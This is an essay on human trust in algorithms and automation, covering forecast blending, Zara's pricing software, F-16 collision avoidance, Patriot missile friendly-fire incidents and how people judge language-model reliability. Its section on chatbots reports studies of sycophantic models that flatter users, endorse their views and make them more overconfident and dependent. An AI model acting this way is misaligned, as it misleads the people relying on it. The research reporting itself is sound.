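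Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this idea by asking people online to predict demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. Participants did tend to use constant weights, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants which variables the algorithm used, but not how it combined them, and error fell by 25 per cent. A person who knows that a program has no data on festivals knows when to adjust its forecast. In a third experiment, they encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of private information, which reduced error by 34 per cent.

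A company can also ask people how far the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information it doesn't use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. The worker would answer "60 more" for the festival and "no change" for the ordinary month. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes this method and proves, for a simplified model, that it gives more accurate predictions when people's judgements contain random error. The worker's adjustment includes only her errors about the festival, while a complete forecast would also include her errors about the weather, the season and everything else the program already handles.

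Overrides by trained professionals don't always contain useful information either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendations when deciding on bail. They found that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. A judge may well learn something at a hearing that is not in the algorithm's data, but she needs to be able to distinguish it from things she may also react to that have no bearing on how the defendant will behave.

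### Whether people understand what they helped to make

The economist Kohei Kawaguchi tested whether workers would follow an algorithm more readily if it used their own forecasts. According to the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), he worked with a company that runs drinks vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week, his algorithm chose which products each machine should stock, then used the sales data to update its estimates. In simulations, it increased revenue.

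Workers in the field experiment had a financial incentive to increase sales, but on average they did not follow the algorithm's advice, so revenue did not rise. Kawaguchi also tested a version that asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their answers as the algorithm's starting values. This made workers slightly more likely to follow the advice. HKUST (2022) reports that high-performing workers were more likely than others to ignore the ordinary advice, but more likely to follow the version that included their predictions.

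This is weak evidence that contributing to a system helps people understand it. Workers said they ignored the advice mainly because of the extra work, which has little to do with understanding or trust. Those whose predictions went into the algorithm may have followed it because they felt the company respected their opinion, or because their predictions moved its recommendations towards what they already wanted to stock, much as Alibaba's new algorithm moved towards its packers' habits. And if high performers made better predictions, their version of the advice may have been better.

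A company could separate some of these explanations by using predictions from two groups of people in its advice and telling only one group that it had done so. If only the informed group followed the advice more often, the reason would be knowing that they had contributed. If both groups followed it more often by the same amount, the reason would be the advice itself.

The results also varied with working conditions, but accounts differ on how. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) reported that workers were more likely to follow the advice when sales were volatile, while according to HKUST's later summary, they were more likely to follow it when volatility was lower. In both accounts, including workers' predictions helped more in some conditions than in others, so an average effect may not predict the effect on a particular group of workers.

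Control over a system can also give people a false sense of understanding. Schaffer (2017), in *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, ran several experiments that varied how much an aid explained, how much control it gave users and how many errors it made. Explanations and control increased people's trust, satisfaction and willingness to follow advice, but also led them to form incorrect beliefs about the data. For example, a user who moves a slider marked "price" and sees cheaper products appear may conclude that she knows how the program ranks products, although price may be only one of 50 factors in the ranking.

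What people understand about a result depends on what they contributed to it. Someone who sets the goal knows what the result is for, which helps her judge whether it suits the situation. Entering a stock count teaches a person nothing about the goal, but she may trust the result more just because it includes a number she recognizes.

### Whether people can correct the result

The ability to change a result has a larger effect on whether people use a system. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, studied the tendency to reject an algorithm after learning that it is imperfect, even when it is more accurate than people. Participants predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model based on the same facts. The researchers told them that the model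 was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid a bonus for accuracy.

Participants had to choose in advance between the model's forecasts and their own. Some could not change the model's forecasts if they chose them, and others could change them within limits. One experiment had 288 participants in a laboratory, and another had 816 online.

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model in the laboratory | Chose the model online |
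|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | Not tested |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | Not tested | 71% |
| Adjust each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | Not tested | 68% |

The size of the permitted adjustment made no detectable difference. With a limit of 2 percentiles, even someone who made the largest permitted change to every forecast, always in the right direction, would reduce the average error only from 17.5 percentiles to about 15.5. People therefore seem to have wanted some control over the forecast, even if they couldn't make it much more accurate.

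In a third experiment, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. In the first round, the researchers decided how much each person could adjust the model's forecasts. After learning how accurate their forecasts had been, participants chose a method for the second round. People who had been free to make adjustments in the first round were more likely to choose to use the model's forecasts unchanged (30 per cent, against 12 per cent of those who had not). They also rated the model's accuracy higher relative to their own. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people who couldn't adjust the model's forecasts made none of their own, and so did not learn how inaccurate their own forecasts would have been.

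In the second round, people who used only their own judgement were off by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts freely were off by 20.3, those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, and those who left them alone were off by 18.2. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Being able to adjust the forecasts improved people's results because it led them to use a model that was more accurate than they were, and limiting the adjustments stopped them from spoiling its forecasts.

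This experiment gives little support to the claim that people should trust a result more because they can correct it, since participants had no facts that the model lacked and therefore little basis for corrections. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may help when forecasters have important extra information. If the model were worse than its users, the same preference for control would do harm, because a token right to adjust the model would persuade them to rely on it.

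People prefer forecasts they can adjust, whether the forecasts come from a person or an algorithm. When Dietvorst and colleagues let people adjust another person's forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, the share who chose them rose from 21 to 41 per cent. For an algorithm's forecasts, the share rose from 46 to 69 per cent.

People seem to value control over an algorithm's output more than control over its inputs. In an economic experiment reported in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021), participants were significantly more willing to use an algorithm if they could change its forecasts afterwards, while influence over its inputs had only a limited effect. This fits the small effect Kawaguchi found, because a worker who supplies a forecast must still accept the program's output unless they can also edit it.

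The right to reject advice may also keep people using a system for longer. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants repeatedly set prices in competition with each other and could adopt an algorithm to help. More of them adopted it when it only recommended prices than when it set prices for them. Adoption ranged from 45 to 86 per cent, depending on the condition and the stage of the experiment. It fell over time, especially when the algorithm set the prices.

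### What Zara's managers corrected

Zara's managers could override the recommendations of its pricing software, which makes it a useful test outside the laboratory. In a 2008 pilot, the software increased revenue from clearance sales by almost 6 per cent. But after Zara introduced it more widely in 2010, managers too often ignored its recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined data from seven clearance campaigns to find out why.

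Before they had the software, managers set prices mainly by how soon the stock would run out, and they merged price categories to have fewer decisions to make. These habits persisted. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week the stock would take to sell was associated with a 2.3 per cent increase in the probability of managers departing from the recommended price, and a 10.8 per cent increase in the size of the departure. Each additional price they had to set was associated with increases of 6.8 and 22.6 per cent respectively. Managers of franchises, which other companies own, tended if anything to follow the software more often when they had more prices to set.

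The software was designed to maximise revenue, which can mean keeping a price high even though some stock will be left over. A manager who is worried about a full stockroom will see that recommendation as a mistake and correct it, even if she has no information that the software lacks, because she is judging it by a different goal.

Zara then changed what managers saw. It first displayed the revenue measure that the software was designed to maximise, but this had no significant effect. Later it added a reference point so that managers could tell whether a figure was good or bad. Franchise managers had been following 46.4 per cent of recommendations, and the two changes together raised that share by 9.5 percentage points. Managers of Zara's own stores followed the software only slightly more than before. According to the UCLA Anderson Review, they had already begun to take the measure into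 account before it appeared on their screens.

Learning what the recommendations were for, in a form they could interpret, helped these managers even though they had no part in building the software and its calculations stayed the same. People who set a system's goals already know what its recommendations are for, and companies can also explain this to everyone else.

### When the advice contains the user's own guess

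A system that blends a person's forecast into its own can make that person's forecast look better supported than it is. Suppose the vending-machine worker predicts sales of 100 cans, the program's own forecast is 140, and the screen shows only the average, 120. The worker feels that the program roughly agrees with her, because the figure on the screen is only 20 cans from hers. But her own guess makes up half of the average, and the program's independent forecast was 40 cans higher than hers.

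In general, if the system gives her forecast H a weight of v and its own forecast A the rest, the difference between the figure on the screen and her forecast is

S − H = (1 − v)(A − H)

where S is the figure on the screen. With equal weights, the system halves every disagreement. If it gave her forecast a weight of 90 per cent, the screen would show 104, and she would see near-perfect agreement with a program that expected sales to be 40 per cent higher than she did.

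Blending the two forecasts can improve accuracy. Suppose that she and the program are each typically off by 20 cans, and that their errors are unrelated. The average of their forecasts will typically be off by only about 14, so 120 is the best estimate available and she should accept it. If she instead treats 120 as a second opinion and combines it with her own forecast again, she counts her forecast twice. Weighting each figure by its apparent accuracy, she will settle on about 113. She will believe that this estimate is typically off by less than 12 cans, when it is really off by about 15, so she will be more confident but less accurate than if she had accepted 120.

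Statisticians and economists call this correlation neglect, or treating two sources as independent when they share information. It is the same error as trusting two aids that share a database, except that here the shared source is the user. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses it mathematically for a person who has some private information, receives an AI system's recommendation and may combine the two imperfectly.

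Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues on radiologists who received predictions from an AI system. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information, and did not allow for the overlap between the two. If a radiologist and an AI system both identify a shadow on a scan as a tumour, they may be making the same mistake. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists can overcome these errors, hospitals should usually give each case to either a person or the AI, and only rarely to a person with the AI's help.

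In later work on fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people respond too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overrate the accuracy of their own information, not because they underrate the AI's. The best policy in their experiment was to let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and give people the uncertain cases along with its prediction. Almost all of the benefit came from dividing up the cases rather than from showing people the prediction.

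The simplest remedy for the vending-machine company is to show the worker her own forecast, the program's forecast and the average. She can then see that the two forecasts differ by 40 cans and look for the reason. If she knew the weights, she could work out the program's forecast from the average, but few people would do that calculation at work.

### Chatbots that return the user's view

A prompt, the text a user types to a chatbot, can mix several kinds of input. Suppose the worker writes, "Iced tea sold badly in May and I think it will flop in June. Explain why to my manager." She has supplied a fact, a forecast and a goal. The chatbot will probably produce a fluent explanation of why iced tea will flop, perhaps mentioning cool weather and a rival brand. If this makes her more certain of her forecast, she is treating her own opinion as independent support. She can't subtract her contribution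 from the answer, as she could from an average, because the chatbot doesn't give it a fixed weight.

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

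Agreement can also make a chatbot seem impartial. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues ran three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics with chatbots that either agreed with them or challenged them. Short conversations with an agreeing chatbot made people's views more extreme and made them more certain of those views. Participants saw the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the challenging one as biased.

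These experiments reveal little about accuracy because personal conflicts and political opinions don't have answers that can be marked right or wrong. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths (2026) used a task that does, asking 557 people to discover a hidden rule about number sequences with a chatbot's help. Someone who suspects that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two" will learn little from more examples such as 4, 6, 8 if the real rule is "any numbers that go up". Examples chosen to fit her guess make her more confident without bringing her closer to the truth. An ordinary chatbot reduced discovery and raised confidence about as much as one that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. People who received random examples of the real rule discovered it about five times as often.

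The value of a chatbot's agreement depends on how often it would have agreed with a wrong answer. Suppose the worker's forecasts are right half the time, and after she states her view, the chatbot agrees with 90 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Its agreement then raises the chance that she is right only from 50 to 53 per cent. Its disagreement is more informative, because she is wrong two thirds of the time when it disagrees.

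Now suppose she gives the chatbot the sales figures but not her forecast, and it reaches the same conclusion as she does in 75 per cent of the cases where she is right and 25 per cent of those where she is wrong. When they agree, the chance that she is right is now 75 per cent. She should still tell the chatbot about the festival, because it needs that fact.

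## Trust in systems with a narrow set of outputs

A chatbot can answer the vending-machine worker with almost any text. Many automated systems have a much shorter list of outputs: a smoke alarm sounds or stays silent, and the ground-collision system in an F-16 fighter has a single manoeuvre. Output scope is the range of different outputs a system can produce. It is separate from authority, so there are four combinations:

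| | Only informs or advises | Acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| **Few possible outputs** | A light that warns a pilot the ground is near | A ground-collision system that pulls the aircraft up |
| **Open-ended outputs** | A chatbot that drafts a plan | An AI agent with permission to send emails, change files and spend money |

The Patriot missile system's place in this table depends on its mode. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching modes changes the system's authority to fire but not its set of possible outputs.

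### An argument for trusting narrow systems

Many people would feel safer relying on the collision system than on the agent. One argument for this preference has three premises:

1. If a system has few outputs, its users can recognise its failures.
2. If users can recognise its failures, they can learn how reliable it is.
3. If they learn how reliable it is, their trust will be calibrated.

The oil-pressure light in a car seems to be an example of a system with a narrow set of outputs. A driver who checks the oil whenever the light comes on will soon know how often it is right. But she has no reason to check while the light is off, so if the pressure drops and the light fails to come on, she may find out only when the engine seizes. Even though the light has only two outputs, she can easily recognise a false alarm but not a missed warning.

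### How the F-16's collision system works

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is a good test of the argument because its output scope is very narrow. It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, typically because he is disoriented, overloaded with tasks or unconscious from the forces of a tight turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to such crashes.

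Niedober, Ho and colleagues describe in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* how the system keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The computer projects the aircraft's path, works out the profile of the ground ahead and compares the two. If the path is about to meet the ground, the computer rolls the wings level at the last moment and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times their normal weight. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

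The developers had to define "the last moment". Earlier designers had used height above the ground, but 100 metres is plenty in level flight over a plain and far too little in a steep dive. The Auto-GCAS team used time. Test pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. In all conditions, pilots did not mind an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the point where a hard pull-up would only just clear the ground.

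An aircraft flying at 250 metres per second covers 375 metres in 1.5 seconds. Those 1.5 seconds also have to allow for every error in the map, the aircraft's estimated position and the predicted pull-up. If the engineers allowed a larger margin, the system would take over early enough to annoy the pilot.

The designers of Auto-GCAS had three goals, in order of priority: not to harm the pilot or aircraft, not to interfere with the mission, and to avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and it can't save a pilot who has done so.

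Pilots had switched off earlier warning-only systems because of false alarms. An analysis in 2005–06 found that these warnings had not reduced the rate of such crashes in fighter and attack aircraft. Warnings and automatic pull-ups have equally narrow scopes, but only an automatic pull-up can save a pilot who has passed out, because it has the authority to control the aircraft.

### Why test pilots came to trust it

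Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots. The pilots said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and they liked its manoeuvre because it was the wings-level pull-up they had learned in training.

Pilots can probably also recognise failures more easily when the system performs a familiar manoeuvre. A pilot who would have pulled up in the same way can tell if the system pulls up too early or too gently, but would find it harder to judge an unfamiliar escape route, even a better one.

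*Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports more from the same group. Eleven of the pilots marked their initial and final trust on a graph, against how capable they thought the system was. Most started with too little trust and ended just below the line where trust equals capability. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as calibration with some healthy scepticism. However, the pilots supplied both figures, so the graph shows only that their trust came to match their own opinion of the system. The researchers also acknowledge that helping to develop the system may have biased the pilots in its favour.

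Although their profession prizes self-reliance, most of the test pilots were comfortable with level 7 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts and then informs the person. But some thought that Auto-GCAS would help their colleagues and that they would not need it themselves, an attitude that could lead to disuse.

Other comments suggested misuse. Three of the 15 pilots said that having the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. The pilots also disagreed about a cue on the head-up display, which projects information in front of the pilot's eyes. Two arrowheads move toward each other as the ground gets closer and meet when the automatic recovery begins. The cue gives pilots a chance to pull up first, but they could also use it to fly as close to the ground as possible.

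Slightly bolder flying would not cancel the system's benefit. The designers intended it to prevent up to 98 per cent of the crashes in past records. If it prevented 98 per cent of future crashes too, pilots would have to get into 50 times as many such emergencies before the number of crashes returned to its old level. But the 98 per cent figure comes from accidents among pilots who had no such protection. Pilots who rely on the system to save them may get into kinds of emergencies that its designers did not plan for.

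### What pilots can learn from rare activations

Operational pilots have much less direct experience of the system than test pilots do. Choi used data from a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots to study their acceptance of it. Only 17 of them, about 12 per cent, reported that the system had ever activated while they were flying. The surveyed pilots' trust was related to their personal characteristics, their situation and what they had learned about the system.

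A single activation is weak evidence of reliability. To be 95 per cent confident that a system works at least 98 per cent of the time, an observer with no other evidence would need to see 149 successes in a row. No pilot will see that many, and the whole Air Force has not yet done so. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto-GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. At the same confidence level, twelve successes in a row would rule out only success rates below about 78 per cent, and a list of saves leaves out any failures. Flight tests and analysis of past crashes provide stronger evidence.

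Pilots get plenty of first-hand evidence about false alarms. A pilot who has flown 300 times without an unwanted pull-up can be 95 per cent confident that they happen on fewer than about one flight in 100. Whenever he flies low, he can also check the system's estimate of the danger by comparing the arrowheads with his own judgement, even if the system doesn't activate. But if the system fails to pull up when he is unconscious, he will probably die, so other pilots have to learn about such failures from accident investigators.

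Although Auto-GCAS has only one manoeuvre, its users can learn from experience how often it interferes but not how often it would save them. The argument for narrow systems fails on the second point. This difference in evidence may also explain why false alarms mattered so much to the test pilots.

Most pilots depend on what others tell them to judge whether Auto GCAS works in an emergency. Stories of pilots it saved have spread widely. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee who lost consciousness in an F-16 and later met the people who had tested the system that saved him. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* reported that the Air Force had declassified the cockpit video. Such stories show that the system can work in a real emergency, but not how often it does.

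Rumours can spread in the same way. Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that Auto-GCAS had failed in a crash, but the aircraft did not have it installed. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS but had used a different system. Test pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it than if a manager or engineer did.

For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Sadler and colleagues interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of the study. They concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. Pilots' trust developed through healthy scepticism and reports of lives saved, and they tended to blame faults on hardware. To the researchers' surprise, activations did not harm the system's reputation. They also found that the system's arrowhead symbols could change how pilots flew in operations.

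Blaming the hardware may be reasonable, since a broken sensor isn't evidence of a flaw in the software. But the pilot needs both to work, so if broken sensors prevent one recovery in 20, he should expect the system to fail at least that often, however good its software is.

### Patriot's mistakes in 2003

The Patriot missile system fits the argument less well, because its crews trusted it too much despite its limited task, short list of outputs and long history of testing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US units fired on 11 occasions during the main combat phase of the 2003 Iraq war. Nine engagements were against ballistic missiles. In the other two, Patriot destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people.

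The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) identifies several contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world, and were so broad that the Tornado matched them as it began its descent.
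- The Tornado's transponder did not answer the battery's encrypted challenge, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic.

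The crew followed the rules for self-defence. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired again, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher will fire. Because the target did not exist, the missile that was launched homed in on the F-18 instead.

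Patriot's short list of outputs did not help the crews recognise these errors, because a missile symbol looks the same whether the object is a missile, an aircraft or interference. The crews knew what the system had reported, but they needed independent evidence to tell whether it was correct.

A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. According to Hawley, developers did not fully correct this in the software, and the information did not reach operators' training or procedures. Crews learned from drills and from a culture that he summarises as "trusting the system without question", so the test results did not affect how much they trusted the system.

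Patriot's good record against ballistic missiles was also poor evidence that it could recognise friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success, but noted that the nine enemy missiles had appeared among some 41,000 coalition flights. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but worked poorly when most of the aircraft in the sky were friendly.

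Those figures make Patriot look far more reliable when errors are counted per flight than per engagement. It shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, an error rate below 0.01 per cent, but two of its 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes. The comparison is rough, because not every flight passed near a battery. Even so, the rate per engagement is the one that matters to a crew deciding whether to fire.

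A system with few outputs may still have to handle many kinds of inputs. Hawley traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot used that logic at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. Auto-GCAS has an easier problem, since mountains don't move and engineers can map them in advance. Systems with few outputs may often seem trustworthy because they work in a limited range of conditions, which is a better reason to trust them than having few outputs.

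A narrow scope can make a system's failures easier to test and teach, but operators still need the training. If a system can make only a few kinds of mistake, instructors can show operators an example of each. A defender of the argument could therefore say that Patriot's crews were badly trained, and that the system's narrow scope would have helped them if they had been trained better. The Army did later add incidents like those of 2003 to its training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that similar incidents continued in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

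### Why authority makes failures harder to handle

Crews also had trouble stepping in because Patriot did so much of the work itself. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments to study how increasing automation affects people. They ranked systems by "degree of automation", which rises when a machine takes over a later stage of a task, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or does more of the work within a stage.

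With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but when the automation failed, people performed worse and were less aware of the situation. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information.

These results concern a system's authority to act more than the scope of its outputs. For example, a plant with six valves could use a system that marks a failed valve, one that recommends closing it, or one that closes it automatically. All three choose from the same six valves, so they have the same scope. But the operator of the third has the least practice at diagnosing faults and may not be following events when the system closes the wrong valve.

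*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) came close to isolating this effect in a simulated targeting task. In two automated versions of the task, the computer located and identified the target, but the pilot kept control of weapon release in only one. Both versions reduced tracking errors compared with manual control, but pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they controlled weapon release than under full automation.

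Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings allow designers to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so designers should base their principles on observing real work. The 2003 Patriot shootings illustrate the difficulty, since each had several causes. Missing codes and poor communications contributed to the loss of the Tornado. The loss of the F-18 resulted from a false radar track and an order that had an effect the officer did not intend. The 18 experiments are better evidence of a general risk than of how badly any particular crew will perform.

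Auto-GCAS has full authority over its manoeuvre but largely avoids eroding pilots' skill and attention, because they fly the aircraft until the last moment. They stay in practice and usually know what the aircraft is doing. Patriot's crew, by contrast, may watch a screen for hours before they have to make a decision. The effect of authority on skill and attention therefore depends partly on how much of the time the system is in control. If pilots began to rely on Auto-GCAS as their cue to pull up, they could lose some of this practice and awareness.

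### How US officers respond to autonomy and oversight

Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, tested how descriptions of a military AI system affect officers' trust in it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, many of whom could become generals or admirals. As he describes in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), some officers read about a system for tactical decisions on the battlefield, and others about one for strategic decisions. The system operated under either human or machine oversight. A comparison group read a description that mentioned neither the level of decision nor the oversight.

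Officers' trust in strategic AI was 18.8 per cent lower than the comparison group's when a machine oversaw it, and 10.5 per cent lower when a human did. Both differences in average trust were statistically significant, but only the one under machine oversight was also significant in Lushenko's analysis of changes in the probability of trust. Officers supported tactical AI under machine oversight more than they trusted it. They may have felt that the US needed such weapons whether or not they trusted them.

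Strategic decisions usually have a wider range of possible outputs than tactical ones. A strategic adviser might propose a blockade, a negotiation or a new alliance, while a targeting system picks from a list of targets. But strategic decisions also have higher stakes and take longer to prove right or wrong. The lower trust in strategic AI is therefore not clear evidence that a broad scope makes officers trust a system less.

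*AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports Lushenko's latest results, which come from another experiment in the same month. Each officer rated nine imaginary military technologies with randomly varied features. Lushenko converted the ratings from a five-point scale to a 0-to-1 scale.

| Feature | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | 0.59 |
| Shared human and machine control | 0.68 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 |
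| Maximum precision | 0.70 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 |
| International regulation | 0.67 |

The difference between full autonomy and shared control amounts to about a third of a point on the original scale. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. The number of civilian deaths mattered far more. Going from the fewest deaths to the most lowered trust by 0.31, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. Officers also trusted AI more for protection and gathering intelligence than for strikes, and full autonomy reduced their trust further when the purpose was a strike.

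Lushenko applies these findings to strategic decision-making, although the scenario described the Army using a new technology in a large war and did not mention strategic deliberations. The officers never used the technology or saw it make a mistake, so their answers show what they would want to know before trusting a system, but not whether their trust would stay calibrated after a year of working with it.

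These officers were wary of full autonomy, while most of the Auto-GCAS test pilots were comfortable with a computer that acts first and informs them afterwards. The pilots had seen their system work, and it exists to save their lives, whereas the officers were judging unfamiliar systems, some of which would kill people. Output scope may also have contributed to the difference, since the pilots knew that Auto-GCAS could do only one thing. However, neither group compared systems that differed only in their number of possible outputs.

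## Trust in systems with open-ended outputs

The F-16's ground-collision system has only one manoeuvre, so pilots who hear how many aircraft it has saved know what it did each time. A chatbot can do many kinds of task, so someone who hears that it has given a dozen good answers also needs to know what the questions were. A dozen accurate translations of business letters are good evidence that the chatbot can translate the next letter, but weak evidence that it can check a lease.

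A system's success at a task is mainly evidence of how well it does similar tasks. Suppose a user has seen a chatbot succeed 60 times and never fail. If all 60 tasks were of one kind, she can be 95 per cent confident that it succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time on such tasks. If they were instead three each of 20 different kinds, and success at one kind is no evidence about the others, she can be 95 per cent confident only that it succeeds at least about 37 per cent of the time on any one kind.

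Real tasks overlap more than this, since translating a letter and summarising it require some of the same abilities. But the user isn't told which tasks overlap, so she has to guess, probably based on which tasks would be similar for a person.

A chatbot's user can test it easily by asking questions whose answers she already knows, or by asking the same question in different words, whereas a pilot can't safely rehearse blacking out near the ground. She learns most from these tests about how the chatbot handles similar questions. If she asks the chatbot to explain or check its own answer, its response may contain the same mistake.

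### How people generalise from one answer to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, on subjects that included law, literature and arithmetic.

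For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing one answer did not change what people expected of the other. Wrong answers were more likely to change expectations than right ones, with a program trained on the responses estimating the average chance at 46 per cent and 32 per cent respectively. Mistakes on easy questions seemed especially damaging. People were unlikely to revise their expectations of how well the model would answer chemistry questions after it got a basic question about colour right, but were more likely to do so after it got that question wrong. People reacted similarly to target-detection aids that failed on easy trials.

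These inferences would often be reasonable about a person, but they can fail for a language model. Llama-2, an early open model, calculated an economic quantity correctly but then got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It worked out which position a player held after a series of swaps in a football match, but failed on an almost identical puzzle. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right.

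Vafa and colleagues express a model's success rate in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where the sum runs over all questions x, and t is 1 if the model f answers x correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The term h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions that are x. In an ordinary test, the examiner fixes these shares in advance. In real use, they depend on the model, because people choose what to ask after seeing what it can do.

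A more capable model can therefore have a lower success rate in use. In the researchers' example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, and its user realises this. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Its user concludes that it can do all mathematics. With 100 questions of each kind, the results would be:

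| | What the user asks | Right | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Arithmetic only | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Model B | Arithmetic and both kinds of calculus | 200 | 100 | 67% |

Model B also gives its user 100 more correct answers. She is worse off with it only if a wrong answer harms her more than a correct one helps her, which could easily happen in medicine or engineering.

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's estimated expectations with the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When they weighted errors for a user who must be 99 per cent sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 had the lowest score, 0.379. They concluded that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

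The evidence that stronger models mislead people more is weak. The highest score under the strict weighting was only 0.392, for Alpaca, a much smaller model. Because this weighting counts errors so heavily, the score is roughly the average doubt people had about the questions a model got wrong. On such questions, people gave GPT-4 about a 62 per cent chance of being right and Alpaca about 61 per cent. Making fewer errors also barely raises a model's score. The experiment shows more clearly that people could not foresee the errors of any of these models.

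All eight models are now old, and people have since had much more practice with chatbots. Vafa and colleagues expected that how people generalise might change as they came to understand the models better, and recommended repeating the survey over time.

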